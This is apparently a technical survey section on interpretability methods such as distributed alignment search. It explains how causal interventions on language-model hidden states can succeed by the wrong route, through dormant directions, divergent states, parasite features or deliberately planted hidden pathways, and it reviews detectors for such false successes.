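A nonlinear map's higher score is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a linear map missed something in the language model. For example, the nonlinear versions of DAS that did better on cities in the BlackboxNLP competition could have learned which cities belong together during their own training.

The theorem isn't evidence for a linear code either. It removes one kind of evidence for nonlinear codes, but a network may still have a nonlinear code, which a linear map would miss. Yao and colleagues avoided this problem in Pythia-1b by patching heads and neurons, which needs no trained map.

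To provide evidence about how layer 4 of BERT handles agreement, a nonlinear map would need to switch verbs between singular and plural for nouns absent from its training data, and fail to do so on a BERT with random weights. It would also need to do clearly worse when trained for the match algorithm. This last condition probably requires a map of limited flexibility, since a large enough RevNet might fit both algorithms.

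## When a linear map succeeds by the wrong route

Linear maps can't fit every algorithm the way unrestricted nonlinear maps can, but even a swap along a single direction can change the verb by a route the model doesn't normally use. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether it is always a problem.

### Two directions that do nothing alone

A swap along a direction can change the verb only if the two sentences have different values along that direction and movement along it affects the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a direction can get these two properties from two unrelated sources. One is a disconnected direction, which differs between the sentences but which later layers ignore. The other is a dormant direction, which could change the output but has the same value in both sentences. Their illusory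 direction is halfway between the two,

$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}).$$

If the two hidden states differ by $\Delta$ along the disconnected direction, swapping along $v$ moves the base by $\Delta/2$ along both the disconnected and dormant directions. The movement along the dormant direction then changes the output, even though the source sentence has no distinctive value along that direction to copy.

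An MLP has many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but adds a vector of only 768 entries to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity, the null space of the output matrix, have no effect on what the MLP adds. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on one such MLP, using sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives something. DAS found a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names, although an earlier circuit analysis had found that this MLP's role was negligible. They argue that a similar direction probably exists in every MLP between two parts of a network that pass information through the residual stream, and that probably not all of these MLPs use it. They also found a direction for name order in the residual stream that held up in further tests, and they consider the residual stream, where most DAS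 studies of agreement intervene, less prone to the illusion.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, object to the word "illusion". They return to a small network that Makelov and colleagues had used as an example. For an input $x$, its three hidden neurons have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first neuron is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third determines the output. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, replacing the base's component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ with the source's changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes 5, as intended, but the change comes from the second neuron, which is zero for every input when there is no intervention.

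Makelov and colleagues test for the illusion by discarding the part of a direction that lies in the null space and repeating the swap with the rest. If the effect mostly disappears, they count the direction as illusory. Wu and colleagues apply the test to the third neuron, which everyone agrees is the right answer. The part of $(0, 0, 1)$ outside the null space is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and swapping along it gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction.

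The swap formula in this calculation is meant for directions of length one, but $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ has length 0.45. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling the direction, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, would make the problem worse, but the rescaled swap gives exactly 5. The illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, because a network with one output has only one direction outside the null space. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in an example this small.

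Wu and colleagues' broader point, which doesn't depend on the scaling, is that hidden states naturally vary in ways that the next matrix ignores, so a correct direction can lie partly in its null space. They also question the evidence from GPT-2. In the MLPs, the DAS directions had an IIA of only 0 to 4.2 per cent, although the model got 91.6 per cent of the sentences right. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far a swap reduces the model's preference for the original name, and this reduction can be large even if the preference rarely reverses.

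### States that no sentence produces

The disagreement is partly about what a successful swap is supposed to prove. A dormant pathway is an objection to the claim that the model normally uses this direction to make the verb agree, but not to the claim that the direction can control the verb. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, explicitly say that the objection depends on the claim, and they look beyond null spaces to any hidden state that ordinary inputs don't produce.

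Grant and colleagues found such divergent states with all three methods they tried: adding a difference in means, rebuilding states with a sparse autoencoder, and DAS. These states are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from a state at the right-hand edge and the second from one at the top gives a point $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, outside the circle. They prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce a point outside nearly every shape except a box aligned with the axes.

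A divergent state is often harmless. For example, if later layers respond only to whether a value is positive or negative, an unusual combination of values may have no effect. But a divergent state undermines a claim about the model's normal mechanism if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive for natural states.

Grant and colleagues construct an example in which a network sums the outputs of three neurons and classifies a state as A if the total is positive and as B otherwise. The third neuron is inactive for every natural state. When they add the difference between the class means to each of the two possible B states, the network classifies both as A. In one case the positive score comes from the first neuron, which also responds to some natural A states. In the other it comes entirely from the third neuron. The success rate is 100 per cent, but the second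 success is not evidence of how the network normally recognises A.

Side effects may also appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the unaltered network never chooses a third class while a separate context value is below 1. After the intervention, it can choose that class when the value is just above 0.75. An experimenter who tested only lower values would miss this side effect. A number flip could likewise produce "are" in every template sentence but have side effects in sentences outside the templates.

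To partly address this, Grant and colleagues add a term to DAS's training objective that moves each changed state towards the average of natural states with the intended values. If the subject of "The key to the cabinets" were changed to plural, this would be the average state for sentences with a plural subject and a plural attractor. In a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama, the extra term brought the changed states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. In an artificial task, training on this term alone reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the resulting maps worked better on classes they had not been trained on. They warn that reducing divergence lowers the risk of a hidden pathway but does not rule one out, and they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

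### A rule that English does not have

Sutter and colleagues describe how a parasite feature can produce a false finding. The feature joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. The model can ordinarily use both directions, so the false finding needs neither a null space nor a dormant direction. For example, a model may need the subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she", and its number to choose between "is" and "are". A parasite feature that joined the gender direction to the number direction would make gender appear to control the verb.

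They tested this with a made-up rule, under which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one:

- The man next to the counter → is
- The woman next to the counter → are

Both subjects are singular, so a competent model predicts a singular verb after both.

An invented example shows how a linear map can still appear to find the rule. Suppose the hidden state has two entries, $d$ for gender and $s$ for steering. Masculine subjects have $d = -1$ and feminine ones have $d = 1$. All sentences have $s = -1$, and the model predicts a plural verb only if $s > 0$. The masculine base is $(-1, -1)$ and the feminine source is $(1, -1)$, so the source minus the base is $(2, 0)$.

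A one-dimensional swap along the direction $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ changes $s$ by

$$2\cos\theta\sin\theta = \sin 2\theta,$$

which is at most 1. The best direction, at 45 degrees, brings $s$ to zero, exactly on the threshold, and the verb stays singular.

Now use the invertible linear map

$$(d, s) \mapsto (d,\, s - d).$$

The map sends the base to $(-1, 0)$ and the source to $(1, -2)$. Copying the first coordinate from the source gives $(1, 0)$, and reversing the map gives $(1, 1)$. The swap raises $s$ by 2, and the model now predicts a plural verb.

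The difference is that a rotation has to read and write along the same direction. For any invertible linear map, swapping one coordinate has the form

$$h^* = h_b + \big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\, w, \qquad r \cdot w = 1,$$

where $r$ is the direction it reads and $w$ the direction it writes. A rotation forces $r = w$. The map above reads gender along $(1, 0)$ and writes along $(1, 1)$, so the whole difference in gender becomes movement in $s$.

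### When such a map exists

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map of this kind exists under three conditions, provided the two directions aren't parallel:

1. The model has a steering direction with a threshold $t$. Above $t$ it gives one output, and below $-t$ the other.
2. The model has a separating direction, along which one class of inputs always lies above $\delta$ and the other below $-\delta$.
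3. The classes are far enough apart compared with the scatter within each of them,

$$\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{spread}} > \frac{\text{max} + t}{2\delta}.$$

Here "gap" is the smallest distance between $t$ and the absolute value of any state's position along the steering direction, and "max" is the largest of those absolute values. "Spread" is the largest difference along the separating direction between two inputs of the same class.

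The third condition ensures that a suitable multiplier exists. Suppose the map turns each unit of difference in gender into $k$ units of steering. Two subjects of different gender are at least $2\delta$ apart, so $2\delta k$ must exceed max + $t$ to push every base across. Two subjects of the same gender differ by at most the spread, so $k$ times the spread must stay below the gap. Otherwise, a swap between "woman" and "queen" could change the verb. If gender values in the example ranged from 0.8 to 1.2 on each side, with $t = 0.2$, any $k$ between 0.75 and 2 would work, including the map above, which has $k = 1$.

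These conditions don't require gender and number to interact in the model. But for pairs of the same class, the proof works by showing that the output doesn't change, so the model must already follow the algorithm on unaltered sentences. Pythia-1b doesn't follow the gender rule. Copying "woman" into its own sentence leaves the verb as "is", but the rule requires "are", so no alignment map could have perfect IIA over all pairs. Sutter and colleagues instead look for a change in the verb when the genders differ and no change when they match.

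A second theorem shows that a rotation can also join the two directions, but under stricter conditions. The main condition is that $\delta$ must exceed max + $t$. In the example, this would hold if gender were at $d = \pm 2$. The 45-degree swap would then raise $s$ by 2 and make the verb plural.

### Gender and number in Pythia-1b

Sutter and colleagues changed the hidden state of Pythia-1b at the last token of the subject. They compared a one-dimensional rotation, as in ordinary DAS, with a slightly richer map that rotates the whole state and then multiplies the first two coordinates by an invertible 2×2 matrix. They trained each map on 400 pairs and tested it on 50 others. The rotation had some effect, but not consistently across layers. The richer map had a strong effect in many layers, and the strongest in layer 4.

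The gap between the two maps differed in other models. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best log odds-ratio for the made-up rule was 2.8 with the richer map and 2.0 with the rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both reached about 2.5, so the rotation alone multiplied the odds of a plural verb by about 12 when the subject changed from masculine to feminine. The rotation is a special case of the richer map, yet it did better in most of GPT-2 Medium's layers, so training had evidently not found the best version of the richer map in those layers. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether the rotation had found a parasite feature in that model.

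To see what the richer map had captured in Pythia-1b, they moved hidden states to points across the plane of the two mapped coordinates and recorded how the verb preference changed. Masculine and feminine sentences were separated along one diagonal, but the preference switched between singular and plural verbs along the perpendicular diagonal. All the unaltered sentences lay in the region where the output stayed singular.

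The same thing happens in the invented example. The mapped states, $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, -2)$, differ along one diagonal, but the verb depends on the sum of the two coordinates, which is $-1$ for both. After the swap, the state is $(1, 0)$ and the sum is 1.

For true number agreement, the same kind of map worked best in layer 2, with a log odds-ratio of 4.3. Singular sentences lay in the region for singular verbs and plural sentences in the region for plural verbs, so the direction that separated the sentences also changed the verb. This difference in where the unaltered sentences lie is better evidence than the right angle, because the 2×2 matrix can stretch the plane and change its angles.

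Replacing the whole hidden state would also expose this parasite feature, and it helps to find the right layer and token. In the invented example, replacing the state for "man" with the one for "woman" leaves $s$ at $-1$, and the verb stays singular. In Arora and colleagues' tests of real number agreement in Pythia-1b, replacing the whole state had most of the effect of DAS.

Testing on new words is not enough to expose a parasite feature. Sutter and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the sentiment. They trained the richer map to make the topic, entertainment or food, control the answer. On nouns and adjectives absent from the map's training data, changing the topic made the target answer 37 times more likely relative to the other one. The map had learned a general distinction between topics, not a list of words. (Swaps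 within a topic also shifted the answer, so this was not a clean success.)

### Carrying the one

The gender rule is implausible as a theory of English, and checking the model's unaltered verbs would rule it out. Sutter and colleagues' second case is more worrying because the hypothesis is plausible. A model adding 27 and 64 might store a variable for whether to carry a one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

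Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99 per cent of such two-digit sums right, but rotations can't align it with the carry variable. This was also the only task in the BlackboxNLP competition on which a nonlinear extension of DAS didn't improve results. The richer linear map did align the two, with at least 96.6 per cent accuracy in layer 20. An experimenter could easily have concluded that Llama has a linear carry variable that rotations are too limited to find.

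The plot for this map again showed separation along one diagonal and steering along the other. Sutter and colleagues then removed the two-dimensional subspace from the hidden state. If Llama used this subspace to carry, removing it should have caused errors in addition. Accuracy was 98.8 per cent, compared with 99.1 for the unaltered model and 99.12 ± 0.13 after they removed random planes. The drop is slightly larger than for random planes, but far too small for a variable that about half of all two-digit sums would need. Sutter and colleagues caution that language models can compensate for missing parts, so a small drop is strong evidence, but not full proof, that the subspace is unused.

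They also trained the map to make the carry variable change the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9. Accuracy was again at least 96.6 per cent for every amount. Carrying never changes a sum by 3, so a high score for changing it by 10 is not evidence of a carry variable. Llama may still have such a variable, and Sutter and colleagues mention that it could be nonlinear.

Earlier studies removed number directions and found that verb agreement got worse. A similar test is not possible for the gender rule, because the model cannot apply that rule.

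### Models with a hidden pathway on purpose

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models so that they would know which successful interventions took the wrong route, which nobody knows for certain in an ordinary model. One task was subject–verb agreement after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", with 47 noun pairs, eight prepositions, and singular and plural attractors. The other was choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

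A planted neuron sits in an MLP some layers after the intervention, at the last token, and computes

$$a = \max(0,\; u \cdot x - b),$$

where $x$ is the input to that MLP and $u$ a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set the threshold $b$ slightly above the highest value of $u \cdot x$ on any test sentence. The neuron is therefore silent on all of them, and the model's verbs don't change. An intervention that pushes the state too far along $u$ switches it on. They planted 24 such neurons at a time, half of them along directions in which natural states vary a lot and half along directions in which they hardly vary.

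The neurons' output went straight to the verb scores, into one existing neuron, into 64 existing neurons, or into 128 existing neurons. In the 128-neuron version, Liu and Chen kept each neuron within its normal range, so only the combination of values was unusual. They could measure how much of the result depended on the pathway by switching it off and repeating the intervention.

The table gives results for DAS trained on agreement with a pathway present. Each figure is the percentage of DAS's successes in which the pathway supplied more than half of the preference for the new verb.

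| Model | Straight to the verb scores | One existing neuron | 64 existing neurons | 128 neurons within range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 17 | 26 | 22 | 18 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 47 | 46 | 46 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64 | 76 | 47 | 38 |

On the pronoun task, the first three kinds of pathway accounted for 81 to 100 per cent of successes in every model. Liu and Chen suggest that agreement suffers less in GPT-2 because its natural signal for number is strong. These figures aren't an estimate of how often DAS goes wrong in ordinary models, because Liu and Chen built the pathways to be effective. Some of the successes in the table also don't depend on the pathway, since the verb would have changed without it, though by a smaller margin.

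They also barred DAS from the direction it had found in the unmodified model and from the 32 directions of greatest variance, so any success would seem to need a false route. With the first three kinds of pathway, restricted DAS still changed 16 to 24 per cent of verbs in the Pythia models, but only 20 to 51 per cent of those successes relied mainly on the pathway. The Pythia models therefore seem to encode some information about grammatical number outside the excluded directions.

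### Detecting the wrong route

Liu and Chen then tested whether a detector could pick out the successes that disappear when the pathway is off. Some detectors measure how far the changed state lies from natural states. Others look at what happens in later layers. Their own method, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), repeats the intervention while keeping each later MLP neuron within the range it has on ordinary sentences with the same verb form. If $m$ is the model's preference for the new verb after the intervention and $m_{\text{limited}}$ the preference with these limits in place, then

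$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max(0,\; m - m_{\text{limited}})}{\text{typical preference on ordinary sentences}}.$$

A value above 1 means the limits removed more than the model's typical preference. A second version first moves the later activity towards similar natural activity, to catch unusual combinations.

The next table gives each detector's lowest and highest scores on agreement across the four models. The score is the chance that the detector ranks a random false success above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The first column of scores covers the three kinds of pathway that push some neuron out of its range.

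| Detector | Neurons out of range | Neurons within range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural state | 0.22–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Effect of the unnatural part on other sentences (Grant and colleagues) | 0.68–0.87 | 0.46–0.59 |
| Unusual activity in later layers | 0.76–0.94 | 0.56–0.91 |
| HPC | 0.88–1.00 | 0.63–0.94 |
| HPC, comparing combinations | 0.87–0.99 | 0.75–0.90 |

Distance from natural states was useless or misleading for identifying false successes. In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, false successes were usually closer to natural states than genuine ones, perhaps because triggering a pathway took a smaller push than making a genuine change. Keeping interventions close to natural states, as Grant and colleagues suggest, may therefore not be enough. HPC did much better, but its near-perfect scores in the first column are mainly a sanity check, since it tests for exactly the kind of activity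 that Liu and Chen had planted. On the harder test, pathways within the normal range, the second version did fairly well on agreement but was no better than guessing on pronouns in Qwen2.5.

Training can also steer DAS away from the pathways. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, Liu and Chen penalised unusual activity in later layers. For the first three kinds of pathway, the share of successes that relied mainly on the pathway fell from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. The penalty didn't work for restricted DAS, whose remaining successes still came almost entirely from the pathways. Liu and Chen have not tried the penalty on the larger models.

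In the unmodified models, standard interventions on agreement, including DAS and replacing the whole state, produced essentially no cases with an HPC above 1. Restricted DAS in Qwen2.5 was the exception. When Liu and Chen excluded only the direction of greatest variance and the original DAS direction, 49 of restricted DAS's 154 successes on agreement had an HPC above 1, all at the last token. They treat these 49 as possible false successes, because nobody knows the true route in an unmodified model.

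The clean result for standard interventions is evidence against only some kinds of false route. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 92 per cent of false successes on agreement when neurons left their normal range, but at most 1.5 per cent when they stayed within it. HPC might also miss a parasite feature like the one for gender and number. Because that feature steers along a direction the model can use for real plural subjects, the later neurons could stay within their usual range before "are".
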